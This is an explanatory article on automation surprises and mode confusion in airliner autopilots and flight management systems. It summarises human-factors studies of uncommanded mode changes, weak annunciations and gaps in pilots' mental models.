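# Automation surprises and mode confusion: when automated systems change behavior silently

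## Modes, annunciations and automation surprises

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator was counting on. An operator is anyone who directs or supervises the system, such as a pilot, a ship's officer, a driver or the user of an AI agent. Many surprises begin when the system changes mode, switching from one way of working to another, and the operator does not realize it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have examined the problem since the 1980s. Most of their evidence comes from the flight decks of airliners.

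### What the automation controls

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to hold or change its heading, altitude and rate of climb or descent. An autothrottle sets engine thrust, usually to hold a speed or a thrust level. The US Federal Aviation Administration's certification guidance, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), covers both, along with the flight director, which displays steering cues for the pilot to follow. The flight management system is a computer that stores the planned route and can guide the aircraft along it from takeoff to landing by sending successive targets to the autopilot and autothrottle.

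Pilots can therefore give instructions at two levels, as Sarter and Woods describe in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). When there is time to plan, the crew types a route with its altitudes and speeds into the flight management system and lets the computer fly it. When an air traffic controller wants a new heading at once, a pilot turns a knob on the mode control panel to set a single target, and must then press a button for a mode that will act on it. In Sarter and Woods's simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots, some participants entered a new target without ever activating such a mode, and could not understand why the aircraft did not respond.

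A mode is a state in which the system controls toward particular targets by particular rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. For example, an aircraft can gain speed by adding thrust or by lowering its nose. In some modes the autothrottle holds the chosen speed by varying thrust; in others the autopilot holds it by raising or lowering the nose. The same target speed can therefore produce different flight paths. If the engines are at idle and the autopilot is controlling speed with pitch, the nose has to stay low enough to maintain the speed, and the aircraft descends as steeply as that requires. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guide to procedures and training for airlines, includes this distinction among the things pilots should be able to explain.

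An annunciation is any text, light, sound or touch signal that indicates to the operator which mode a system is in or that the mode has changed. On an airliner, mode annunciations appear mainly on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations on each pilot's main display. It shows the active modes for the autothrottle, for turning, and for climbing and descending. It also shows armed modes, which take over once some condition is met. For instance, a pilot can arm the approach mode well before the aircraft reaches the radio beams that lead down to the runway.

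US certification rules in the eCFR require an indication of the current mode, any armed modes, transitions and reversions. The position of a selector switch does not count, because it shows what the pilot asked for and the system may since have changed mode. For the same reason, the FAA recommends that pilots look at the annunciator every time they select a change on the panel.

### Confusion, error and surprise

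Suppose someone accidentally presses the caps lock key and then types a password. The typist believes the keyboard is producing lowercase letters when it is producing capitals, a mismatch called mode confusion. Typing the password is a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the typist believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. The surprise comes last, when the computer rejects a password the typist knows is correct. The confusion does no harm until the typist presses a letter key, and a glance at the caps lock light would end it.

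Sarter and Woods give a cockpit example with the same structure. On one airliner type, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through a single display, and the mode determined what the number meant. A vertical speed of 2,500 feet a minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost alike on it. A crew that wants a 2.5-degree descent and wrongly believes the display is in angle mode is in mode confusion. Entering the value is the mode error. The crew is surprised when the aircraft descends at 2,500 feet a minute, about four times the rate needed for a 2.5-degree path at a ground speed of 140 knots.

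An automation surprise can occur without a mode error or confusion about the mode. One crew told Sarter and Woods about a flight on which they correctly believed the vertical navigation mode was engaged, but the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent. A controller had earlier held them at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they had not changed the cruise altitude stored in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started down, the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The crew lacked an accurate mental model, which is an operator's working understanding of what a system does and what it will do next.

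Sarter and Woods define mode awareness as the ability to track and to anticipate what the automation does. A pilot who can read every mode abbreviation aloud but cannot say what will happen at the next altitude therefore lacks mode awareness. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk on Boeing's research into the subject, Mumaw (2000) described the test as whether the pilot's mental model matches the state of the airplane.

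Writers use these terms inconsistently. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, note that researchers have called the same class of problem lack of mode awareness, mode confusion and automation surprise. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, reports a definition of mode confusion that includes both the crew's false belief and the inappropriate action that follows from it. Distinguishing belief, action and event is useful because a false belief can last a long time before anyone acts on it, and a good display could still correct it during that time.

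### From word processors to airliners

Psychologists and computer scientists first studied mode errors in office software. Donald Norman classified them as slips of action in 1981, and designers of text editors argued over whether programs should have modes. Larry Tesler of Xerox PARC thought they should not. The devices in this early work changed mode only when a user did something, and the wrong mode could do damage only after a user acted again.

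Aircraft automation went beyond both of those limits, so Sarter and Woods argued that the concept needed extending. A flight management system can change mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or when continuing in the current mode would take it outside safe limits. Once engaged, it can also carry out long sequences without further input. An operator who has lost track of the mode can therefore make an error by failing to step in, whereas a typist with caps lock on makes no error until they type.

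In 1980, Wiener and Curry wrote in *Flight-Deck Automation* that the question was no longer whether a function could be automated but whether it should be. Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, then spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, one of the first airliners to replace many of its dials with computer screens. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* reported in 1989 that the pilots liked the airplane but had reservations about safety. In 1990, Wiener concluded in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that automation had opened the way to new and more serious human errors, even though the equipment was highly reliable. Wiener liked to say that the three most common questions on an automated flight deck were what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods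 added a fourth question, which was how the crew had got the automation into its current mode.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then both at Ohio State University, investigated what prompted such questions. They asked airline pilots to describe specific times the flight management system had surprised them, watched other pilots train for a more automated aircraft, and designed the simulator flight with 20 pilots around events that would expose gaps in knowledge or attention. These methods went further than earlier opinion surveys, which could show that surprises happened but not how.

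Regulators took up the subject in the 1990s, and in 1996 an FAA team reported on weaknesses in how crews managed automation. The FAA says there have been major improvements in design and training since then, but *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) still describes automation surprises as a significant safety concern.

### Three conditions that make surprises likely

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew this work together and concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its operator, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

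Boeing 737-300 pilots repeatedly told Sarter and Woods about an uncommanded mode change (many papers call this an indirect mode change). A pilot selects Vertical Speed mode and sets a rate of climb or descent. If that rate is excessive and the airspeed leaves its target range, the system changes to Level Change mode without any pilot input. This mode change is a protection function, automation that intervenes to keep the vehicle within safe limits regardless of the operator's last instruction. The rate of climb or descent may then change dramatically. A pilot who does not know about the mode change has no reason to expect this, and the pilots' reports suggested that the displays of the time made such changes hard to follow.

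The conditions also make one another worse. Pilots look at the annunciator when they expect a change, so a pilot with a gap in their mental model doesn't look when the new mode appears and doesn't know what it does. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from its observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to get meaning out of the data. They rated the observability of flight mode annunciations very low. Crews in their studies generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior, such as flying through an altitude where it should have leveled off, and by then there might be little time to recover.

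The three conditions summarize patterns across surveys, incident reports and simulator sessions. They indicate where problems tend to occur, but not how likely a problem is on any given flight. Still, the list is useful because each condition identifies something a designer or an airline can change.

### Surprises in systems that work as designed

In most of the cases that interested Woods and Sarter, nothing on the aircraft had malfunctioned. Designers who heard about these events often replied that the system had "performed as designed", which was frequently true of the hardware and software. In many of the 2012 pilot reports that Trippe and Mauro examined, the automation likewise did what the crew had programmed it to do, but the crew thought they had programmed something else. The FAA's current term, "unintended autoflight state", covers any situation in which the automation guides the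 aircraft contrary to what the pilots want, even without a system failure, crew failure or design deficiency.

Automation surprises differ from ordinary breakdowns, but the two can overlap. A faulty sensor can feed wrong data to a computer that then follows its program correctly. A system can also fail silently, continuing to operate or stopping part of its job without warning. Even automation that is working properly can hide a fault elsewhere. Woods and Sarter describe an autopilot that corrects for uneven lift, caused by ice or engine trouble, until it nears the limit of its authority. The crew may then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control, with no idea that anything was wrong.

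### Four ways an operator can fail to know

"The crew did not know" can mean several different things, and accounts of automation surprises often run them together. Four cases need separating:

- A change that is not signalled: the system starts doing something different and no display, light or sound reflects it, as when an autopilot quietly corrects for ice.
- A change signalled weakly: the information is there, but in a form or place that a busy operator easily misses, such as a few altered letters on the annunciator.
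- A change signalled clearly but not understood: the operator notices the signal and does not know what follows from it.
- A function the operator was never told existed: neither the manual nor the training describes it, so the operator cannot anticipate it or recognize it when it acts.

The cases call for different fixes. A brighter annunciation does not help a pilot who reads the name of a descent mode correctly but does not know that the automation will now ignore the altitude limits programmed earlier, and training about modes cannot cover a function the instructors have never heard of. Real events can also be hard to classify. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that their courses taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service, and airlines did not agree on which modes were basic. A pilot might therefore first encounter a mode with passengers on board. This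 is a training problem if the manual describes the mode. If no document available to the crew mentions it, someone has withheld or overlooked the information, and the pilot could not have learned it by studying.

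## How a system changes mode without being told to

An autopilot that changes mode by itself is following rules its designers wrote. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) calls the available modes and the rules for moving between them the mode logic. Each rule changes the mode when an input the computer monitors, such as altitude, meets a condition, such as coming close to the altitude the pilot selected. The new mode's name normally appears on the flight mode annunciator. Several kinds of input can trigger a change, and some give the crew much less warning than others.

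### Reaching a target

Every flight includes mode changes of this kind. Suppose a pilot selects an altitude of 10,000 feet and starts to climb. As the aircraft gets close, the automation switches from climb mode to one that gradually levels the aircraft off. Once the altitude is steady, the automation switches to altitude hold mode. The annunciator shows the new modes, and the pilot, who chose the altitude, usually expects them.

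The climb mode has ended, so if a controller then clears the aircraft to 14,000 feet, the pilot has to engage a climb mode again as well as dial in the new altitude. Sarter and Woods watched ten crews train for the Boeing 737-300, and losing track of this mode change was among the problems they saw most often.

A crew can also be surprised when an expected change does not happen because the rule has a second condition they have forgotten. The 737-300's flight management system calculates where a descent should begin, but the descent starts there only if the pilot has already set a lower altitude on the mode control panel. Otherwise the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude and loses speed. Some pilots had not realized that the altitude on the panel overrides the one in the computer.

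### Protection functions

Of the uncommanded mode changes, pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey most often mentioned the 737-300's change from Vertical Speed to Level Change. In Vertical Speed mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the selected rate, and the autothrottle manages airspeed. If a pilot selects a climb of 3,000 feet a minute in an aircraft too heavy for its engines to sustain that rate, the engines reach their climb limit, the autopilot keeps the nose up to hold the rate, and the aircraft slows.

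Once the airspeed leaves its target range, the automation enters Level Change, in which the autopilot uses pitch to control speed instead of holding the selected rate. In a climb, the nose comes down and the aircraft climbs only as fast as the remaining thrust allows. In a descent, if the selected rate makes the aircraft too fast, the nose comes up and the descent becomes shallower. The abbreviation on the annunciator changes, but the pilot may first notice that the rate of climb no longer matches the one they set.

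A protection function can change several things at once. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues modeled a simplified composite of several real flight guidance systems. If the aircraft in their model flies too fast while the flight director is off, the system turns it on and selects one mode for turning and another for climbing and descending. The crew would suddenly see steering cues based on two modes that neither pilot had chosen.

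### Side effects of other inputs

Sometimes a pilot's instruction also changes the mode in a way the pilot did not intend. The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in February 1990 involved such a change. Sarter and Woods describe three ways to enter that aircraft's Open Descent mode. A pilot could select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, or pull the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode called Expedite. The mode also became active if the pilot merely selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was capturing the previously selected one, a phase that began within 200 feet of that altitude.

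The last of these contributed to the accident. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was inside the 200-foot band, so he had no reason to expect a new mode or check the annunciator for one. In Open Descent, the engines went to idle and the autopilot held the selected speed by descending. The altitude constraints in the flight management system no longer applied. The crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

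Whether an accident like this involved an uncommanded mode change depends on the definition. Butler and colleagues began by defining an indirect mode change as one that occurs without any crew input. That would exclude the Bangalore accident, because the pilot had just selected an altitude. The accident does count if an uncommanded change is defined as one that nobody instructed the system to make, even if the crew had given it some other instruction.

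Default modes create further side effects. In the system that Joshi and colleagues analyzed, pilots never select Roll mode directly. It becomes active when a pilot or the system ends another lateral mode. It can also become active when a pilot presses a button for a vertical mode while the mode annunciations are off. The researchers started with 19 known ways of entering Roll mode and found two more through a computer-assisted proof. None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had been unable to list them all on their own.

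### Lost signals and partial disconnection

Some modes depend on a particular sensor, computer or radio signal. If it fails, the automation may fall back to a simpler mode, keep following its last guidance for a while, or disconnect, depending on the design. The alert also varies, from a warning sound to a small flag on an instrument. In Sarter and Woods's simulator experiment, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed during the final approach. About half of the 20 pilots did not know how the failure would affect the flight management system, and many had trouble noticing it at all. In the separate survey, three pilots reported that after a partial failure they could not tell which subsystems were still working. Failures are rare, so crews get little practice at recognizing the modes that follow them.

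A pilot can also disconnect part of an autopilot by pushing on the controls. On some airliners, enough force on the control column makes the autopilot stop holding altitude while it continues to steer. This lets a pilot override the automation quickly, but because the computer measures only the force, someone who leans on the column by accident can produce the same result. The only sign of the change may be a light going out or an abbreviation changing, and the autopilot can still appear to be on. The aircraft may then drift from its altitude while the crew believes the autopilot is holding it.

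### A descent that stops by itself

*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* (Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2000) follows one uncommanded mode change from its trigger to what the pilot would see. The researchers, who worked at MIT with software safety specialist Nancy Leveson, based the example on the flight management system of the MD-11 airliner. They invented much of the detail, however, and warned readers not to apply any of it to the real aircraft. The example shows how plausible rules can hide a mode change, but it is not evidence that the MD-11 had this defect.

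The flight management system in the model guides the aircraft down a calculated path. A speed limit applies below a certain altitude, called the speed limit altitude. In US airspace, for instance, the limit is normally 250 knots below 10,000 feet.

| Condition | What the automation does | Message to the pilot | Flight mode annunciator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed is more than 5 knots above target | Continues down the path, leaving the pilot to apply the speed brakes | "ADD DRAG" on the navigation display | No change |
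| Speed is above the limit at 750 feet above the speed limit altitude | Enters Descent Path Overspeed mode, makes the speed limit altitude its new target and stops the descent | A speed-limit message on the control display unit | No change |
| Speed falls to 3 knots below the limit | Returns to Descent Path mode and resumes the descent | The speed-limit message disappears | No change |

With the US numbers, an aircraft passing 10,750 feet at 265 knots would level off and resume its descent only after slowing to 247 knots. Leveling off gives the aircraft time to slow down before it enters the airspace where the limit applies. But if the planned path slopes at three degrees, every nautical mile of level flight leaves the aircraft about 320 feet higher above that path, and the crew has to lose that extra height later.

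The aircraft's speed and altitude alone trigger the mode change, without any action by the pilot. The only message about it appears on the control display unit, the keypad and small screen that crews use to program the route. The message covers only the speed, not the fact that the descent has stopped and will restart by itself. A pilot could reasonably take it as a reminder to slow down.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the pilot has no way to know that the mode has changed. They are right about the mode, but the altimeter would show that the aircraft had stopped descending. A pilot who noticed that would still have to work out why, and might select another descent mode while the automation is slowing the aircraft. The researchers suggested alerts for when the descent stops and restarts. The mode would still change without a command from the pilot, but the pilot would be less likely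 to misunderstand the change.

The written specification helps explain how such a gap can survive. Rodriguez (2000) reports in the master's thesis *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* that the passage defining the overspeed mode did not mention any display. The conditions for the drag message were in a different part of the document, and nothing connected the two. An engineer could read the whole definition without learning whether the pilot would be notified.

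### Six design features linked to mode confusion

In 1997, Leveson and colleagues used Sarter and Woods's research to identify six features of software design that can lead to mode confusion. One is the indirect mode transition, as in the interrupted descent and the Vertical Speed reversion. The other five can cause confusion by themselves or make an indirect transition harder to follow.

An ambiguous interface gives the same entry or display different meanings in different modes. Some word processors have separate modes for inserting text and entering commands, so a user who types a sentence in command mode issues a string of commands. The cockpit display shared by vertical speed and flight path angle has the same weakness. Leveson proposed requiring an annunciation for any mode that affects how the computer interprets an entry. Rodriguez found that many variables in the MIT model did not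 meet this requirement.

Inconsistent behavior makes it harder for operators to learn a system and form an accurate mental model of it. In the MIT model, for example, two messages look like a matching pair of instructions, but only one requires action. When the aircraft is more than 5 knots too fast, "ADD DRAG" appears and the pilot has to use the speed brakes. When it is more than 5 knots too slow, "REDUCE DRAG" appears, but the pilot does not have to do anything. If the speed falls to 10 knots below target, the automation adds thrust.

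Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe a more specific form of inconsistency, in which the automation behaves one way in most modes and differently in one or a few. In June 1994, for example, an Airbus A330 on a test flight at Toulouse with a simulated engine failure unexpectedly entered its altitude acquisition mode and crashed. According to Butler and colleagues, that mode lacked the pitch protection that all the others had. A pilot who had learned from the other modes to expect this protection would have been wrong to expect it in this one.

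A system can give too little feedback about what it is about to do, as well as about what it is doing now. Joshi and colleagues found a small example in the switch that turns off a pilot's flight director. The mode annunciations normally go off with it, but they stay on if the copilot's flight director is on, if the autopilot is engaged or if the aircraft is flying too fast. The pilot can see or hear most of these conditions, but has to look across at the copilot's display to check the copilot's flight director. Joshi and colleagues call this a hidden mode, meaning one that affects how the system responds but has no annunciation. They doubted that it would confuse many pilots, but a similar dependence would matter more if it affected the flight path.

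Operator authority limits prevent an operator from putting the system into a hazardous state, but they can also block a maneuver that an emergency requires, and pilots can be wrong about whether a limit is in effect. A related problem is that a command may have no effect in the current mode. One 737-300 crew told Sarter and Woods that a controller had suddenly asked them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left after the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams leading to the runway. They tried the altitude hold and heading modes, but neither would engage, so they switched off all the automation. Sarter and Woods gave the 20 pilots in their simulator a similar request. Most knew only one of the several ways to leave the approach mode, and fourteen believed in at least one inappropriate method.

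The altitude selection at Bangalore is an example of an unintended side effect. Operators can be just as confused when a side effect they rely on doesn't happen. Several 737-300 pilots entered a new cruising speed and assumed that the computer would also use it for the descent, but the descent page kept its old value. If the new cruising speed was lower than the old descent speed, the aircraft accelerated at the start of the descent, when the crew expected it to slow down.

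These features overlap. The interrupted descent, for example, involves both an indirect transition and poor feedback. The features work best as a checklist, since nobody derived them by measuring how much each one increases the risk. In both the MIT study and Joshi and colleagues' work, the analysts flagged suspicious features and left pilots and human-factors specialists to decide whether they would matter in flight.

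Even a pilot who studies the manual can form the wrong mental model if the manual and the software disagree. Rodriguez found such a conflict in the material for the MIT model. According to the pilot's guide, the computer's vertical profile disengages as soon as the pilot selects a descent altitude and a vertical speed, but the software specification required the profile to be active during an early descent. Better annunciations might expose such a conflict, but more training from the same guide would reinforce the error.

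### Why designers keep automatic changes

Joshi and colleagues consider indirect mode changes a natural consequence of giving tasks to automation, and think designers cannot remove them without losing its benefits. For example, during a programmed climb, the system in Rodriguez's thesis climbs to an altitude restriction, flies level until it has passed the point where the restriction applies, and then resumes the climb. Three such restrictions mean three level-offs and three new climbs, so a pilot who had to press a button for each would have to watch for the right moment six times during a busy part of the flight. A pilot who missed a level-off could send the aircraft through an altitude that a controller had assigned to another aircraft.

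Automatic changes can save fuel. The flight management system calculates an efficient descent path backward from the destination, allowing for wind, speed limits and the distance the aircraft needs to slow down, and it has to keep adjusting its targets to follow that path. Protection functions have a stronger justification, because without the change to Level Change mode, an autopilot that kept holding an excessive rate of climb would let the aircraft slow toward a stall. Even side effects can be useful, such as turning a system on when the pilot selects one of its functions, or clearing data that is no longer valid.

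These arguments justify automatic changes, but they do not show that an aircraft needs as many modes as it has. Sarter and Woods recommended reducing the number and complexity of modes, but acknowledged commercial pressure to do the opposite. Airlines want different options, and the best way to save fuel may differ from the best way to fly a precise path. Tony Lambregts, the FAA's specialist in automated controls, attributed much of the complexity to designing autopilots and autothrottles separately. Both systems affect speed, so their modes have to fit together in every phase of flight. Butler and colleagues agreed that a full solution would need control laws that combine the two systems.

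## Why operators miss or misread a mode change that is displayed

Most automatic mode changes appear on the flight mode annunciator, but pilots miss some of them. They can also look at a new mode's name without realizing what the aircraft will do next. To find out why, researchers have put airline pilots in simulators, arranged for modes to change or to be wrong, and recorded what the pilots looked at, said and did.

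### Twenty pilots in a 737-300 simulator

The simulated flight in Sarter and Woods's 737-300 experiment ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco and took about 60 minutes. Fourteen of the 20 participants already flew the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits. The other six averaged more than 5,000 hours in older aircraft and were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each participant flew while an instructor played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer sat behind them, introducing faults and noting responses on a prepared sheet. In quiet parts of the flight, the researchers also asked participants about situations there was no time to simulate.

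Just before takeoff, researchers asked 20 pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen said they would pull the thrust levers back, use reverse thrust and brake by hand. On this aircraft, they would also have to disconnect the autothrottle. Early in the takeoff roll, the autothrottle is in a mode labeled "N1" and drives the levers to takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls the levers back below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes them forward again. At 64 knots the label changes to "THR HOLD", and from then on the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

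When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting the autothrottle, three of the sixteen realized they had left out a step. The other thirteen did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. One of the four pilots who answered correctly thought that disconnecting it was simply standard procedure, and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

These pilots answered a question about an aborted takeoff rather than performing one. In a real aborted takeoff, the levers would start to move under the pilot's hand, which is a strong clue. Two participants argued that they could hold the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted that they would, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to advance has no reason to keep hold of them.

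More than 70 percent of the pilots also had trouble with six other tasks:

- Predicting the mode annunciations during the takeoff roll. Five pilots named both autothrottle labels, but only one predicted the whole sequence of annunciations.
- Saying when the go-around mode, used to climb away from an abandoned landing, becomes available. Five knew that this happens as the aircraft descends through 2,000 feet above the ground.
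- Leaving the approach mode. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none.
- Explaining how the automation controls speed in each of the computer's two types of descent. Nine pilots were right about one type and eight about the other.
- Saying where each type of descent ends. Twelve were right about one and nine about the other.
- Describing the effects of losing the glideslope, the radio beam that gives the angle of descent, above and below 1,500 feet. Only 15 percent knew that the effects are different lower down.

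The last three tasks had two parts, so a pilot could know one and still fall short.

The 20 pilots were much better at giving the automation instructions than at predicting what it would do with them. Fewer than six had difficulty with routine work: changing a route, joining a course defined by a radio beacon, programming a holding pattern, loading an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. But 13 had trouble using the computer's lateral navigation mode to fly a course away from a beacon. That mode only flies toward waypoints, so the pilot first has to create one farther out, but the display did not show this rule.

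Most of these tasks tested knowledge, but the glideslope failure also tested whether pilots would notice a change. When the beam failed at about 3,000 feet, the glideslope indicator and the flight director's steering bars vanished from the main attitude display, and a warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to realize what had happened even though they were looking at the display, though Sarter and Woods did not time the responses precisely. At 140 knots on a three-degree path, an aircraft descends from 3,000 feet to the runway in about four minutes. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a fault.

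Twenty volunteers recruited through one airline cannot give a precise rate for all pilots. Even if they had been a random sample, 16 out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate of about 56 to 94 percent. That range still makes it unlikely that only a few weak pilots had the problem.

The results might also have reflected the quirks of one early design. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, therefore studied crews on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of the time, in a simulated full flight. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the A320's systems act more independently and are more tightly linked. A study of one aircraft type cannot establish that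 cause or show that the newer design was worse overall. Both airliners entered service in the 1980s, so neither study shows how pilots manage with the latest displays.

### Looking at a label without acting on it

The 737-300 study did not record where pilots were looking, so it could not reliably separate those who never saw an annunciation from those who saw it and misunderstood it. Sarter later worked with Mumaw, at Boeing, and the psychologist Christopher Wickens on an eye-tracking experiment to distinguish the two groups.

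Mumaw described the study's design in the talk on Boeing's research. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles using real airline checklists and procedures. The flight included ordinary disruptions, such as a runway change and controller instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed route. The experimenters also put false labels on the annunciator three times, twice for the pitch mode and once for the autothrottle. Afterward, they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

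Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported in 2007 that the pilots they studied watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than they watched the indications of what the automation was set to do. The pilots often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed automatic mode changes.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman report how 20 pilots handled one event. The aircraft was cruising with its vertical navigation in a submode labeled "VNAV ALT". In that submode, the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot changed to "VNAV PTH". Four pilots did so in time. Nine others looked at the "VNAV ALT" label but took no action, and the remaining seven apparently never looked at it. Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft stayed level and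 did not understand why.

The same label therefore seems to have failed in two ways. Seven pilots did not look at it, and a more conspicuous signal might have caught their attention. The nine who looked may have read it correctly without knowing what it implied for the descent.

Similarly, very few of the pilots who looked at the false labels or incorrect mode settings corrected the problem. The false labels are weaker evidence than the missed descent, because a pilot who noticed an odd label but saw the aircraft flying normally might reasonably have left it alone.

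Eye tracking cannot settle what the nine pilots were thinking. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot's eyes can rest on a display while the pilot is working out a complicated radio message or thinking about an upcoming vacation, so a recorded glance does not prove awareness. Pilots can also notice movement on an instrument from the corner of an eye, so the absence of a glance does not completely rule out awareness.

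For this reason, Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures, such as what pilots say during the flight and how well they can explain the modes. They consider an appropriate control action the best single measure, since a pilot who corrects the mode has probably seen and understood the label. But the pilot in the 737-300 study who disconnected the autothrottle out of habit took the right action without understanding the mode, so this measure can also mislead.

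### Rules the display does not explain

A mode label is an abbreviation for a set of rules, and pilots can only use it if they remember the rules. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested this knowledge by asking 202 airline pilots to explain surprising events in which the automation had worked as designed. The researchers could use 178 of the questionnaires. Each pilot was given a takeoff event and two of four other events, and could offer as many explanations as they liked. The table shows, for each event, the percentage of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

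| What happened | Why the automation did it | Pilots with only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn toward the runway's radio course, the aircraft flew through it and came back from the other side | The aircraft approached at too great an angle, too fast or too close in to turn in time | 83.1% |
| During a climb, the pilot selected an altitude the aircraft had already passed, and it kept climbing | The automation had begun capturing the earlier altitude and was no longer responding to new selections | 49.4% |
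| Just after takeoff, the pilot selected a turn, but the aircraft continued straight ahead | The automation does not allow turns until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48.3% |
| The pilot correctly entered a new runway, but the aircraft stayed on its old heading | The change left a gap in the programmed route, so the computer kept the last valid heading | 29.2% |
| On a correctly programmed descent, the aircraft missed its altitude restrictions | The result depended on calculations involving position, height, speed and energy that the pilot could not see | 21.3% |

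Mauro and colleagues attributed these differences to how much of the automation's logic a pilot could reconstruct. Most pilots understood the runway course overshoot because it can happen for the same reasons when a pilot flies by hand. The altitude and takeoff events depended on rules with no equivalent in manual flying. To explain the last two, pilots needed to know how the flight management computer stores a route and calculates a path.

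The events in the table also differ in what information is missing. In the altitude event, a flashing label showed that the aircraft was starting to capture the selected altitude, yet only about half the pilots could explain what happened next. The takeoff restriction is harder to detect because most aircraft have no annunciation of the height at which the automation will begin to turn. The pilot also cannot change this height.

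The respondents had between 205 and 20,500 flight hours, but those with more experience did no better. Neither time spent flying automated aircraft nor the source of their training made a significant difference. Most pilots said they knew a moderate or large amount about automation, and fewer than 5 percent said they knew little. Many who could not explain these events must therefore have thought they understood the automation fairly well.

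The differences between events are more informative than any single score, because the exact percentages depend on how the pilots were tested. They had only a brief written description and no cockpit displays, and some of the events might not have applied to the aircraft they flew. But they did not have to fly while they thought.

Experience helped with some tasks in the 737-300 simulator. Five of the six pilots in training entered a target and forgot to engage a mode to act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Nine of the experienced pilots knew that an excessive climb rate would make the aircraft leave Vertical Speed mode, but none of the trainees did. However, eight of the 20, including five experienced pilots, tried to start an approach without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

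Routine flying probably teaches pilots about events that happen often and have an obvious cause, but it is less useful when the cause stays hidden. Mumaw listed poor feedback, the lack of a teacher and apparently inconsistent behavior among the reasons automation is hard to learn on the job. The runway event has all three problems. A change works smoothly if the pilot makes it before a point shared by the old and new approaches, but can leave a gap after that point. To a pilot who does not know this rule, the same entry seems to work only on some days.

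### Looking where a change is expected

Gaps in knowledge can also keep a pilot from looking at the annunciator. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, describe monitoring as an effort to make sense of the situation. Pilots usually look at an instrument to check whether it shows what they expect, rather than simply reading the instruments in a fixed order. If the reading is very different, they are surprised and try to work out why.

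Checking displays when a change is expected is an efficient way to monitor a cockpit, which has far more information than anyone could read continuously. It works well for a planned level-off, when the pilot knows roughly when to look for the new mode label, but not for an uncommanded mode change that the pilot has no reason to expect. Expectation may also explain why the 747 pilots often failed to check modes they had selected themselves. After pressing the button, they already believed the mode was on.

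People can also miss something unexpected when it is right in front of them. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in which almost half the viewers, who had to follow part of the action in a video, failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it could help explain how a pilot can look at the annunciator and still miss a new abbreviation.

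Pilots also can't make up for this by watching closely all the time. Mumaw and colleagues report that performance on tasks requiring sustained attention can fall noticeably within 15 minutes. Research has found that pilots' minds wander during monitoring, although they may be able to suppress this when they expect a short, important period. An unexpected mode change may come while their attention is elsewhere. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it."

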